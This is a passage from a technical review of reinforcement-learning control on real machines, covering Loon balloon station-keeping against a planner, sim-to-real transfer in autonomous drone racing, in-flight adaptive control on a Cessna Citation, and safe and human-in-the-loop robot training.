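| Score on Perciatelli44's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Computing time per step | 131 ms | 1.1 ms |

The planner kept the balloon in range for 1.8 more hours a day. With 10,000 flights, the statistical uncertainty in each controller's time in range is below 0.7 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap.

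The planner needed about 120 times as much computation as the learned policy, but this is a weak argument for learning here because the planner still needed only about two minutes of computing for a two-day flight. The computer also does not have to be on board, since operators can send commands by satellite, and Loon ran its navigation in a data center.

Pasetsky and colleagues then varied the planner's settings, using 1,000 flights for each. The planner still beat Perciatelli44 when it improved only one random starting plan instead of choosing among 100, and when it replanned every 288 minutes. It no longer did so only when it looked 90 minutes ahead or replanned every 576 minutes. It did worse with a 24-hour horizon than with a 12-hour one.

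The Gaussian-process correction helped the planner most. The planner did better with a single column of corrected winds, which it treated as constant over time and distance, than with the full but uncorrected forecast. Perciatelli44 received the same corrected column, so better wind information does not explain why the planner outperformed it.

### Why the learned controller lost

By default, the planner used the same balloon equations as the public simulator. Perciatelli44 had trained mainly in Loon's simulator, although its developers tuned it for another 14 million steps in the public one before releasing it. This difference gave the planner an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, because the planner also won with a much cruder model of the balloon.

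Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that either Perciatelli44's network cannot represent good long-term strategies, or it did not train enough. Insufficient training is at least part of the explanation, because Perciatelli44's score rose by about 7% when Agarwal and colleagues trained it further in the public simulator with the same network design. Pasetsky and colleagues estimate that this stronger agent stays in range about 34% of the time based on that score, or about 38% based on a chart by Greaves and Castro. Against it, the planner's lead would shrink from 7.7 percentage points to between 1.4 and 5.4.

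Remembering earlier observations may also help. Agarwal and colleagues built an agent that does this. Trained from scratch for 10 to 12 hours, it performed worse than Perciatelli44. When it started by imitating Perciatelli44, it performed better than Perciatelli44 but still worse than the further-trained version. Pasetsky and colleagues propose training Perciatelli44's network to imitate their planner. If the network could match the planner, the network's design would not be what limits Perciatelli44.

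The learned controller held up better when forecasts were very bad. The simulator creates the true wind W by adding noise b to the forecast W₀, and Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied that noise by a factor μ:

$$W = W_0 + \mu\, b$$

The planner lost its lead at about three times the normal noise, and Perciatelli44 did better at higher levels. The planner treats its wind estimate as certain, so it optimizes a detailed route through winds that may not exist. A planner could also account for the uncertainty that the Gaussian process already supplies. Perciatelli44's input caps extreme wind speeds, which may keep the network's inputs within the range it saw in training. The crossover point is approximate because the test used only 100 flights at each noise level.

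Not every planner does well. Pasetsky and colleagues tried a second one, which combines 512 random variations of a plan and gives the better ones more weight. It kept the balloon in range 30.1% of the time, about the same as Perciatelli44 on those flights. But 92 of its 1,000 flights ended early because the pressure in the balloon became too high, which never happened with the other two controllers.

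Bellemare and colleagues wrote that forecast errors, sparse measurements and the need for real-time decisions "rule out the use of conventional control techniques". That claim now looks too strong. The flight results are still valid, because Loon claimed only to have beaten its own previous system, and it did so in real winds. The evidence that the planner is better comes entirely from simulated flights within 10 degrees of the equator, in generated winds with artificial forecast errors. If real forecast errors are much larger than the simulator's, or structured differently, the ranking could change. A side-by-side flight test of both controllers, like the one over Peru but with more balloons, would be much more informative than another 10,000 simulated trials.

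### Learned control on other balloons

Researchers have since trained policies for several other kinds of balloon. *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* (Jeger, Lawrance and colleagues, 2023) went furthest toward practical use. Its policy flies a balloon to a target by commanding an altitude, and is rewarded for getting close quickly with little actuation. In 30 indoor trials with artificial wind, the median miss was 23.4 cm. In six outdoor flights of about 10 km each, with all computation done on board, the balloon missed its target by 360 m on average. This is good evidence that learned balloon control works outside Loon, though reaching a target once is a different task from staying near it for weeks.

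Schuler and colleagues simulated balloons that get their lift from air heated by the sun. One policy kept a balloon within 50 km of its station 75% of the time in April, but they had trained it only on forecasts with reasonably varied winds. Results also improved when they doubled the reward within 25 km of the station. Heading for the center is apparently worthwhile on a 20-hour flight with plenty of spare power.

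*Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues, 2023) studies balloons that rise by dropping ballast and sink by venting gas. Schuler and colleagues report that these balloons stayed in range 25% of the time, and cite another simulation that reached 12.5%. These percentages can't be used to rank the algorithms because the balloons, winds and flight lengths all differed.

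Loon's balloons could recharge their batteries every morning, but a balloon that steers by dropping ballast and venting gas cannot replace either during the flight. *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026) describes weather balloons that use ballast and gas to choose their altitude and so navigate to places of interest. A controller for these balloons has to weigh each correction against the ballast and gas needed for the rest of the flight.

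### Human operators at Loon

In Loon's early days, people often steered the balloons remotely. Candido (2019), in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, recalls that they tended to choose the straightest paths possible. Loon's automated navigation, which did not yet use reinforcement learning, sometimes made the balloons zigzag instead, like sailboats tacking into the wind. The first time this happened, the staff were so surprised that they overrode the system. The first balloon they allowed to finish the maneuver set a flight-time record from Puerto Rico to Peru.

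In late 2017, Candido found four balloons waiting over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico and suspected a configuration error. But the forecasts showed the winds would soon change and carry the balloons straight back to the island. The winds did change, and the balloons got back sooner than they would have on the usual loop across South America. By 2019, software directed the balloons' movements while a team of flight engineers monitored them all around the clock.

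Bellemare and colleagues describe station-keeping as a problem for which "neither conventional methods nor human intervention suffice". These stories partly support the claim about human intervention. People had poor intuition about routes, and each balloon needed a decision every three minutes, or 480 a day, with each decision drawing on a large amount of wind data. But Candido chose the stories because they were surprising, and he does not say how often an override helped. Loon's published flight tests compared two automated systems and did not include a human navigator. The evidence shows that people were bad at steering a fleet by hand, but it doesn't rule out that human intervention could help.

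A planner would also change the human's job. Pasetsky and colleagues' planner still outperformed Perciatelli44 when it made only five plans a day. Each plan is a route on a map, and a person could review five a day for one balloon. That would leave time to study a confusing route, as Candido did when he had to stare at the first zigzag for a while before he understood it.

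## From simulation to the real machine

The planner that outperformed Loon's learned controller has done so only in simulation, and its lead might not hold in real winds. Any policy trained in a simulator may similarly perform worse on the real machine, and this difference in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Drone racing offers some of the best evidence on how to narrow the gap, because races provide exact times, many crashes and human champions for comparison.

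### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator calculates motion from equations that leave out some physical effects. When the Delft drone began to fly faster, Bahnam and colleagues had to extend their model of its dynamics. They added a drag term that grows with the square of the speed, and two corrections for how oncoming air changes the propellers' thrust.

Actuators cause further errors because the motors' top speed falls as the battery drains, so full throttle produces less thrust at the end of a race than at the start. Sensors drift, saturate or fail in ways that simulators rarely reproduce, and delays may be longer than in training. Contact is especially hard to simulate because the forces between touching objects change within milliseconds and depend on friction and small details of shape. This is a serious problem for walking robots and robot hands, but a racing drone can mostly avoid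 it, since touching anything usually means a crash. The Delft simulator treats the drone as a point and ends the run when it hits a gate.

Training can make these errors more harmful. The algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, which may include maneuvers that work only because the simulator is wrong.

Some simulation errors matter much more than others. In *AirGym*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a policy for hovering a simulated drone by altering the drone without retraining the policy. They made the drone 25% harder to rotate, slowed its motors, weakened its turning forces by 20%, or delayed its rotation measurements by 20 ms. Each time, the drone recovered from a brief push and returned to within a millimeter of its target height. But when the throttle needed for hovering was off by 20%, the drone settled 64 cm too low or 43 cm too high. The policy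 commanded thrust and rotation rates, so the conventional inner loop probably absorbed the rotational errors, while nothing corrected the thrust as the integral term of a PID controller would have.

### Measuring the machine

System identification means choosing the simulator's parameters to match measurements from the real machine. In the simplest version of the Delft thrust model, the propellers give the drone an acceleration of

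$$a = k_\omega \sum_{i=1}^{4} \omega_i^2$$

where ω_i is the speed of motor i. Engineers fly the drone, log its acceleration and motor speeds, and pick the constant that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible:

$$\hat{k}_\omega = \arg\min_{k} \sum_n \Big( a_n - k \sum_{i=1}^{4} \omega_{i,n}^2 \Big)^2$$

For the racing drone, this constant was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶. With all four motors at their top speed of 3,100 radians per second, the formula gives an acceleration of about 60 m/s², roughly six times gravity.

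The full model has 30 parameters, and some required special experiments. The drone carries its battery at the front and its computer at the back, so spinning it around one axis tends to start a rotation around another. To measure this, the team removed the propellers, threw the drone into the air with a spin and read its gyroscope as it fell.

The motors need their own model, because their speed is not proportional to the throttle command u:

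$$\omega_c = (\omega_{\max} - \omega_{\min})\sqrt{k u^2 + (1-k)\,u} + \omega_{\min}$$

With the team's values, half throttle produces about 65% of top speed and 43% of full thrust. A simulator that made thrust proportional to throttle would get the thrust wrong on nearly every command.

Even careful measurements describe only one drone under the conditions of the test flights. On the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces, torques and motor speeds differed substantially from the model's predictions, sometimes by more than 30%, so a policy that works only if the model is exact would have crashed.

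### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a new set of parameters ξ from a chosen range, and the policy has to fly whatever drone results. The training objective becomes the expected return over all these drones:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \right] \right]$$

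The inner expectation is the expected return of policy π on a drone with parameters ξ, and the outer one averages that return over the distribution p(ξ). Ordinary training is the special case in which p(ξ) contains a single set of parameters. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well and still crash the drone under a few combinations of parameters.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect of the range on real drones. They identified the parameters of two drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, and trained separate policies for each with every parameter varying by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. They also trained a general policy on a range wide enough to include both drones. Each policy then flew a figure-eight course three times for 12 seconds, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. The smaller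 drone's results were:

| Randomization | Average reward in simulation | Average reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| General policy | 70 | 49 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomization performed best in simulation but failed on the real drone. It crashed in only 0.6% of 1,000 simulated runs, so the simulation results did not reveal the problem. Its maneuvers were fitted to the exact drone modeled in the simulator, and the real drone was slightly different.

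A policy trained to fly a wider range of drones flies more slowly. A drone's top speed around a bend of fixed radius is proportional to the square root of its sideways acceleration. If its thrust might be 30% lower than expected, the safe speed drops by about 16%, and if it might be 50% lower, by about 29%. A policy that can't identify the drone it is flying has to allow for weak thrust even when the drone is strong. Ferede and colleagues' general policy lost the most speed and passed 31 gates, against 38 or 39 for the best specialist.

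The evidence that 30% randomization is safer than 10% is weaker. All the flights with some randomization went well, and the difference in crash rates appears only in simulation, where the larger drone crashed in 1.5% of runs at 10% and 0.1% at 30%. But the gap between simulated and real reward shrank from 18 points at 10% to 7 at 30%, so the more heavily randomized policies were at least more predictable.

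Randomization also helps outdoors, but it doesn't make flights reliable. Huang and colleagues trained policies to follow a figure-eight path, some with random forces and timing offsets in training and some without, and flew them in a moderate breeze. At 1.6 m/s, randomization cut the tracking error by 41% and raised the success rate from 30% to 60%. At 2.5 m/s, it cut the error by 25%, but half the flights still failed.

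The method also works for images. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) randomized the lighting, viewpoint, background and appearance of the gates in simulated images. A vision network trained on those images steered a real drone about as well as one trained on real data.

### Learning the simulator's errors

Adjusting parameters can't add an effect that the equations lack. A residual model can. Engineers record how the machine really moves, subtract the simulator's prediction f, and train a model g to reproduce the difference:

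$$\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = f(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{u}_k) + g(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{u}_k)$$

The policy then trains in the corrected simulator. A learned actuator model applies the same idea to one component: a small network learns from flight logs how a motor responds to commands, and replaces a formula like the one above. Both kinds of model are reliable only in conditions similar to those in the logs, which is a problem if the aim is to fly faster than anyone has before.

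Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, used a residual model for its sensors. In 2022 it became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races, a result published in 2023. Swift estimated its position from a stereo camera, motion sensors and detected gates. During preparation, a motion-capture system measured its actual position, using cameras around the room to track markers on the drone. The team used these measurements to train the residual model, which modeled the errors in Swift's estimates. Swift's policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as human pilots do.

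Swift won several races and set the fastest time by a small margin. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) calculates from Swift's published recordings that its best lap took 5.11 seconds and the best human lap 5.19. The human pilot reached a higher top speed, so Swift was probably faster because it flew a better line.

Bosello and colleagues raced an autonomous drone in a hall without motion capture, so no one could measure its true position. They used a planned route and an MPC controller instead of a learned policy. A human pilot won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the autonomous drone's 5.60. To allow for errors in the model, they had planned the route as if the drone's maximum thrust were only 3.8 times its weight, although the real figure was about 7, and this margin made the route slower.

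### Adapting during flight

A policy could avoid much of the cost of randomization if it could work out during flight which drone it has. The usual design uses one network φ to summarize recent observations and actions, and passes the summary **z** to the policy:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \phi(\mathbf{o}_{t-k}, \mathbf{u}_{t-k}, \dots, \mathbf{u}_{t-1}, \mathbf{o}_t), \qquad \mathbf{u}_t = \pi(\mathbf{o}_t, \mathbf{z}_t)$$

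For example, if full throttle has recently produced less acceleration than usual, the summary can reflect a weak battery, and the policy can brake earlier.

Ferede and colleagues tried a simpler version, giving their policy its last one to three actions or states as extra inputs, and found no clear improvement. The policy did no better even when they gave it the drone's exact parameters, so missing information was probably not what limited it. They suggest that longer training or different settings might be necessary.

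Verraest and colleagues had more success with a network that has a proper memory. It tracks the battery's effect on the motors and estimates the angle of the camera on the drone. The same policy can therefore fly different drones without anyone first measuring each camera's angle, which is slow and often has to be repeated after a crash. The cameras' optics still need calibrating.

### Training the Delft policy

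The policy that won in Abu Dhabi relied on system identification and heavy randomization, with no residual model and no memory. Its network has 24 inputs, three layers of 64 units and four outputs. It has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 2.9 million in Loon's network.

The team trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used RL algorithms. During training, the policy puts out a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, so it automatically tries variations. PPO flies many simulated runs with the current policy and calculates the advantage Â of each action, which is how much better things went than the value network predicted. It then adjusts the policy to maximize

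$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π_old is the policy that flew the simulated runs, and π_new is the policy with the adjusted network weights θ. Their ratio ρ measures how much more likely an action has become. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad action's by more than 20%, does not improve the objective further. If an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, however, the minimum makes the objective reflect the full harm.

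The limit is needed because the advantages come from flights with the old policy and become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. Agyei and colleagues note that clipping prevents updates large enough to destabilize learning, though PPO may need more data than algorithms that reuse old experience. A fast simulator can generate that data quickly. Ferede and colleagues trained their policies for 100 million steps of 10 ms, equivalent to about 12 days of continuous flight.

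The reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{prog}} + r_{\text{gate}} - p_{\text{rate}} - p_{\text{offset}} - p_{\text{perc}} - p_{\Delta u} - p_{u} - p_{\text{crash}}$$

Besides the progress reward and the penalties described earlier, it includes a bonus for passing a gate, r_gate, and a penalty for low throttle, p_u. Some versions of the policy set several of these terms to zero. The penalty that stopped the motors from overheating is

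$$p_{\Delta u} = \lambda_{\Delta u} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \max\big(|u_i[k] - u_i[k-1]| - \Delta u_{\text{thresh}},\, 0\big)$$

For the fastest policy, the threshold was 0.5, so a motor command could change by half its full range in one step without penalty.

The camera penalty, p_perc, is needed because the policy receives the drone's exact position in simulation, whereas the real drone's position estimate depends on seeing gates. Without the penalty, training would not reward the policy for keeping the gates in view. The penalty applies whenever the next gate is more than 60 degrees from the center of the picture. Verraest and colleagues' policy needed no such term because the gate images are among its inputs, and it learned to look at the gates by itself.

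Bahnam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by shrinking the gates in simulation. The real openings were 1.5 m wide, but the simulated ones were 40 to 55 cm wide, depending on the policy. The difference left room for the drone's size and for errors in its position.

The team trained six policies for the competition and named each after its best real time over two laps, so M16 took about 16 seconds. They varied most parameters by 50% when training M23. Considering only the thrust constant, M23 therefore learned to fly drones with a maximum thrust from 3 to 9 g. M16 started as a copy of M17, which had trained with 40% variation in thrust. It then continued training with only 15% variation in thrust, or about 5 to 7 g, while most of its other parameters still varied by 45%.

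Factors other than randomization also separated fast policies from slow ones. M19 and M23 trained with nearly the same randomization ranges but finished four seconds apart. Their rewards and simulated gate sizes also differed, so the comparison by Ferede and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of randomization.

### Calibrating the camera from its own pictures

The drone finds gates in its camera images with a network that marks which pixels belong to a gate. The team trained this network on about seven artificial images for every real one. They made the artificial images by pasting distorted gates onto pictures of warehouses, parking lots and empty halls, and adding random colors, noise and motion blur.

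The conversion from pixels to position also depends on the exact angle of the camera. Its flexible mount shifted after impacts and repairs, and a two-degree error moves the estimated position of a gate 10 m away by 35 cm. Engineers would normally check the estimated position against motion capture, but the competition prohibited external aids, so the team used the gates, whose size and shape were known.

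After a crash or repair, they flew the course with one of the safer policies. For each image, a program then calculated where the gates should appear, given the estimated position and an assumed camera angle, and compared this region A with the region B that the network had marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This score, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. An optimization program tried 40 combinations of camera angles, using earlier results to choose each new one, and kept the combination with the best average score.

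In a test on real race data, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and the resulting angles were within about one degree of a standard calibration. In ten simulated flights with random camera errors of up to two degrees, the average remaining error was 0.14 to 0.71 degrees, depending on the axis. The method corrects the model of the real machine using only the machine's own flights, but it works only because the drone can already complete a slow lap.

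### The race in Abu Dhabi

The competition took place on April 11 and 12, 2025, in a hall with 11 gates. The organizers built the drones and the course, and did not let teams modify or precisely measure the course. M17 won the time trial for AI teams, then won a knockout tournament against human pilots by beating three world champions in a row.

Judging by the heat table, victory seems to have depended more on staying in the air than on winning a close race. M17 won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and M16 won its semi-final in 16.59, but the table gives no finish time for either opponent. It gives no time for either side in the final, so that win did not come from a faster completed run. The often-quoted best time of 16.56 seconds is the drone's own measurement of the semi-final flight, which explains the small difference from the official time.

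However, the drone was clearly faster than its rivals. In the semi-finals and the runner-up race, the human pilots who finished took between 19.14 and 20.74 seconds. The drone was less successful in a race among four autonomous drones. It could not detect other aircraft, flew into another team's drone while lapping it, and came third.

The Delft drone's performance in Abu Dhabi surpassed Swift's in several ways. Swift needed motion capture during its preparation and a stereo camera in flight, and it raced in a controlled indoor environment. The Delft drone used one ordinary camera and no outside measurements at any stage, and it raced on someone else's course. It reached 28.2 m/s, compared with about 22 m/s for Swift, but its course was longer and narrower, so the top speeds aren't a fair comparison of the controllers.

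### Why simulation predicted lap times better than crashes

The fast policies were less reliable. M17 completed five of its seven flights, while M23, the most reliable policy, completed 38 of 43 (88.4%). Seven flights are far too few to establish a crash rate, but Bahnam and colleagues saw the same trade-off between speed and reliability across their policies.

They also flew each policy 100 times in simulation with 30% randomization. The average simulated times were close to the real ones. The simulated success rates were about 90% for every policy, so they did not show which policies would crash more often in reality.

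Lap times depend mainly on thrust, drag and motor response, which the team had measured and put into the simulator. Small errors in these also tend to average out over 22 gates. A single error can cause a crash, however, and on the real drone it was often an error in the position estimate. The simulator did not model these errors realistically. Both of M17's crashes, for example, happened because the accelerometer had saturated. Position fixes were also scarcer than in simulation. Even on the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 images showed enough gate corners to calculate a position. The comparison of times also leaves out the flights that differed most from the simulation, because only completed flights have a finish time.

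M23's success rates were similar on the real machine (88.4%) and in simulation (90%), probably by coincidence. Most of the real failures involved hardware or ongoing development, neither of which was in the simulator.

A result from Zurich supports this explanation. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to race against several opponents at once. The simulation modeled the downwash from other drones. The policy then flew real 220-gram drones without further training. Motion capture supplied the position of every drone throughout, which removed most of the estimation errors that troubled the Delft team.

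The policy completed all 13 of its solo trials. Its best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds, against 17.11 for Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. When four copies of the policy raced each other, they completed on average about 90% of the distance in simulation and 91% in reality, though the real figure comes from only three races. Here the simulator did predict how often drones would crash, apparently because it included the main cause of crashes, other drones.

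These races may also help explain the missing finish times in Abu Dhabi. Schaepper completed all ten of his solo trials, but in five races against one autonomous drone he covered only 53% of the distance on average. He was usually behind and took more risks to catch up. The policy completed all five races. Its advantage over humans in races therefore seems to come partly from not changing its behavior when it is losing, but one pilot is weak evidence for a general claim about people.

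### Separating controller errors from perception errors

When a real flight fails, the cause may be the policy or the information it received. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a fixed-wing drone that was supposed to use its camera to fly up to another aircraft. The early flights failed, and the researchers could not tell whether the policy had transferred badly from simulation or the camera software had lost the target.

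They replaced the real target with an imaginary one. A program used the drone's measured position and orientation to calculate where an object at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera image, then sent the result to the rest of the system as if the camera had detected it. With a stationary imaginary target, the drone flew through the right spot in five of six attempts. The policy could evidently fly the real aircraft, and much of the remaining difficulty lay in detecting a real target.

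The tests also revealed a timing error in the earlier flights. The drone's software had supplied measurements 10 to 20 times a second, while the policy had trained with 40 to 50. Running a policy faster than in training may be less harmful. The Delft simulator advances in steps of 10 ms, equivalent to 100 decisions a second, yet the policy flies well at 500. It responds only to the current state, so extra updates mostly give it fresher information.

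Using an imaginary target did not completely isolate the policy, because the software that tracks the target's distance and motion was still running. When the imaginary target moved, the drone turned away from it in two of eight attempts, probably because this software produced distances far outside the policy's training range.

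## Learning on the real machine

Nearly every policy described so far stopped learning before it controlled a real machine. The Delft drone, for example, raced with network weights that came entirely from simulation. Such a policy can handle the changes its designers thought to simulate, but parts wear out in unexpected ways, and an aircraft with a damaged wing may fly unlike any simulated in training. Engineers have long wanted self-adjusting controllers, and they tested early ones on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s.

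Most training happens in simulators because real data is scarce and mistakes can do harm. Both problems are worse after deployment, since the controller of a damaged aircraft might have only a minute to learn. Continued learning also makes the controller different from the one that engineers tested.

### Learning in flight on a Cessna Citation

*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz et al., 2024) describes a controller that researchers from TU Delft and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet used as a flying laboratory. The controller had to learn to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a commanded rate, one axis at a time. It began every trial with no model of the aircraft and no prior training, and the team erased everything the controller had learned after each trial.

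The method, incremental approximate dynamic programming, does without a neural network. It starts by estimating how small changes in the controls affect the aircraft's motion right now:

$$\Delta \mathbf{x}_{t+1} \approx F_t\, \Delta \mathbf{x}_t + G_t\, \Delta \boldsymbol{\delta}_t$$

Here Δ**x** is the latest change in the measured motion and Δ**δ** is the change in the control surfaces. F describes how the motion continues by itself, and G describes how strongly the controls act on it. A thousand times a second, the program compares the predicted change with the measured one and corrects both matrices. It also gives older data less weight. At the nominal setting for pitch, a measurement loses almost two thirds of its weight in a quarter of a second.

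Next, the program estimates the cost of future errors. Each step costs more the further the rotation rate **y** is from the commanded rate **y**ʳ, and the more the controls move away from neutral:

$$c_t = (\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{y}^r_t)^\top Q\, (\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{y}^r_t) + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t^\top R\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_t$$

The value function is a simple quadratic, where **X** combines the aircraft's state with the command it is following:

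$$V(\mathbf{X}_t) = \mathbf{X}_t^\top P\, \mathbf{X}_t = c_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{X}_{t+1})$$

The program fits P to a window of recent flight data, running this slower calculation 20 times a second. The discount factor is only 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for about 1%. Because V is quadratic, the best change in the controls follows from a formula, which the computer evaluates 1,000 times a second:

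$$\Delta \boldsymbol{\delta}_t = -(R + \gamma G_t^\top P G_t)^{-1}\big[R\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_{t-1} + \gamma G_t^\top P\, \mathbf{X}_t + \gamma G_t^\top P F_t\, \Delta\mathbf{X}_t\big]$$

A trial of a minute or two supplies enough data because there are only a few small matrices to estimate. For mild exploration, the controls moved through a preset pattern for the first 20 to 25 seconds, and then the program added a small sine wave to its commands to keep the data informative.

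The Citation had several layers of protection. *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* (Weiser, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experimental system moved the control surfaces through the autopilot's motors, the pilots' controls kept their mechanical link, and TU Delft staff oversaw piloting and safety. One laptop on board could disengage the learner. Another compared the learned model's predictions with the measured motion, so engineers could intervene if the model deteriorated. The team had also flown the model-learning part by itself before letting the program control anything.

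Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list all 36 trials, of which 29 met the specification:

| Trials | Met the specification |
|---|---|
| Learn, then freeze (November 2022 and August 2023) | 5 of 10 |
| Continuous learning (August 2023) | 11 of 11 |
| Gear and flaps left alone during the trial (December 2023) | 9 of 9 |
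| Gear or flaps moved during learning (December 2023) | 4 of 6 |

Two early pitch trials failed because the program's estimate of G had the wrong sign, so the controller moved the elevator the wrong way. Freezing the model after the first 20 seconds made the error permanent. In roll, the preset aileron movements tipped the aircraft away from level flight before the controller had learned enough to correct it. Continuous learning could compensate for errors in G, but the team had also improved the preset movements by then, so the rise from 5 of 10 successful trials to 11 of 11 has more than one cause. The specification was also lenient enough that the first trial met it even though the response oscillated.

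Extending the flaps to 15 degrees while the controller was learning had no visible effect on its accuracy. Both trials that went on to 40 degrees failed. When the pilots set the flaps to 40 degrees beforehand, the controller worked with slight oscillations, so the failures were probably caused by the large change during the run rather than the setting itself.

The team used flaps and landing gear as stand-ins for damage and did not test engine failure, a stuck control surface or performance in turbulence. It also compared the learner mainly with itself in different configurations, so the flights show that the controller can adapt, but not that it outperforms a good fixed controller.

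To clear a changing controller for flight, the engineers tested the learning procedure rather than any single controller it produced. They used a search program to find the combination of errors in the simulated aircraft, such as a shifted center of gravity or weaker controls, that made the learner perform worst, then tuned the learner's settings against that case. This was enough for supervised research flights, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for ordinary use.

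### A trusted controller as teacher

People could stop the learner on the Citation. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) instead uses a second controller to stop the learner and also to teach it. The learner, called the student, is a neural network that can learn from scratch on the real machine. The teacher is a backup controller that engineers design from a physical model, and its only purpose is safety.

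Engineers first write down the safe region as a set of limits on the state **s**, then draw a smaller region inside it where the student may act freely:

$$\mathbb{S} = \{\mathbf{s} : -\mathbf{c} < C\mathbf{s} < \mathbf{c}\}, \qquad \mathbb{L} = \{\mathbf{s} : -\eta\,\mathbf{c} < C\mathbf{s} < \eta\,\mathbf{c}\}, \quad 0 < \eta < 1$$

If a walking robot must not tilt more than 20 degrees and η is 0.6, the teacher takes over at 12 degrees. The teacher keeps control for a set number of steps, during which it must keep the robot within the outer limits and bring it back inside the inner ones. Then the student resumes control.

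The gap between the regions must be at least as wide as the distance the machine travels before a correction takes effect, since sensing, computing and moving all take time. A racing drone can travel almost the width of a gate in that time, so this scheme suits slower machines better.

The student's own experience goes into one memory and the teacher's rescues go into another. Rescues are rare, and a student that trained on random samples would seldom see them. The program therefore draws more of them when the machine is close to danger. Out of a training batch of N samples, the number that come from the teacher is

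$$n_{\text{teacher}} = \min\big(N,\; \lceil N(\rho_1 V(\mathbf{s}) + \rho_2) \rceil\big), \qquad V(\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s}^\top P\, \mathbf{s}$$

Here V measures danger, and P is a different matrix from the one used for the Citation. V is 0 at the machine's resting point, and every state with V below 1 is safe. With N = 100, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, the batch contains 20 of the teacher's samples when V = 0.2 and 80 when V = 0.8.

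Mao and colleagues ran this on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart that balances a pole. They criticize earlier schemes for assuming that the trusted controller stays safe even when its physical model no longer fits. But their own safety guarantee also depends on the teacher, because their definition of safety requires it to always recover the machine in time. The teacher might not manage that if the robot is on ice or has a broken leg.

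### People who take over during training

Many tasks have no trusted controller to serve as teacher, but a person can do them. The simplest way to use that skill is to record demonstrations and train a policy to copy them. This works until a small mistake puts the policy in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes bigger mistakes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act and has the expert supply the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes the controls when the learner gets into trouble.

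A policy that only imitates has little chance of outperforming its teacher. HIL-SERL, the usual baseline in recent work on robot arms, combines human corrections with RL. The robot starts with some demonstrations and practices the task, receiving a reward only for success. When it goes wrong, an operator steers the arm with a hand-held controller. The system stores the corrections and the robot's own attempts, and a variant of SAC keeps training the policy on them. *GAINS* (2026) describes the resulting performance as superhuman.

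HIL-SERL takes a lot of human effort. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested it on five real tasks and found an average success rate of 81%, with a person in control for 34.3% of the training steps. Adding an automated agent that handles some of the interventions cut the human share to 14.6% and raised success to 88%. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets its agent choose between the learned policy, a policy written as code and a correction of the arm's path, and keeps a human override as a safety layer.

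Other successors to HIL-SERL reduce training time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cut the average from HIL-SERL's 80.7 minutes to 63.0. On the hardest task, an assembly job, the new method succeeded 62.5% of the time after 122 minutes, compared with 10.0% for HIL-SERL after 140. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) starts from an existing policy and learns only a correction to it. It reached success rates above 90% in 40 to 90 minutes. The robot had 15 safety incidents when it trained without a human and 2 with one. *Res-HIL* (2026), which also learns corrections, succeeded earlier than HIL-SERL at putting a peg in a hole and needed less help, but HIL-SERL eventually caught up on the harder version.

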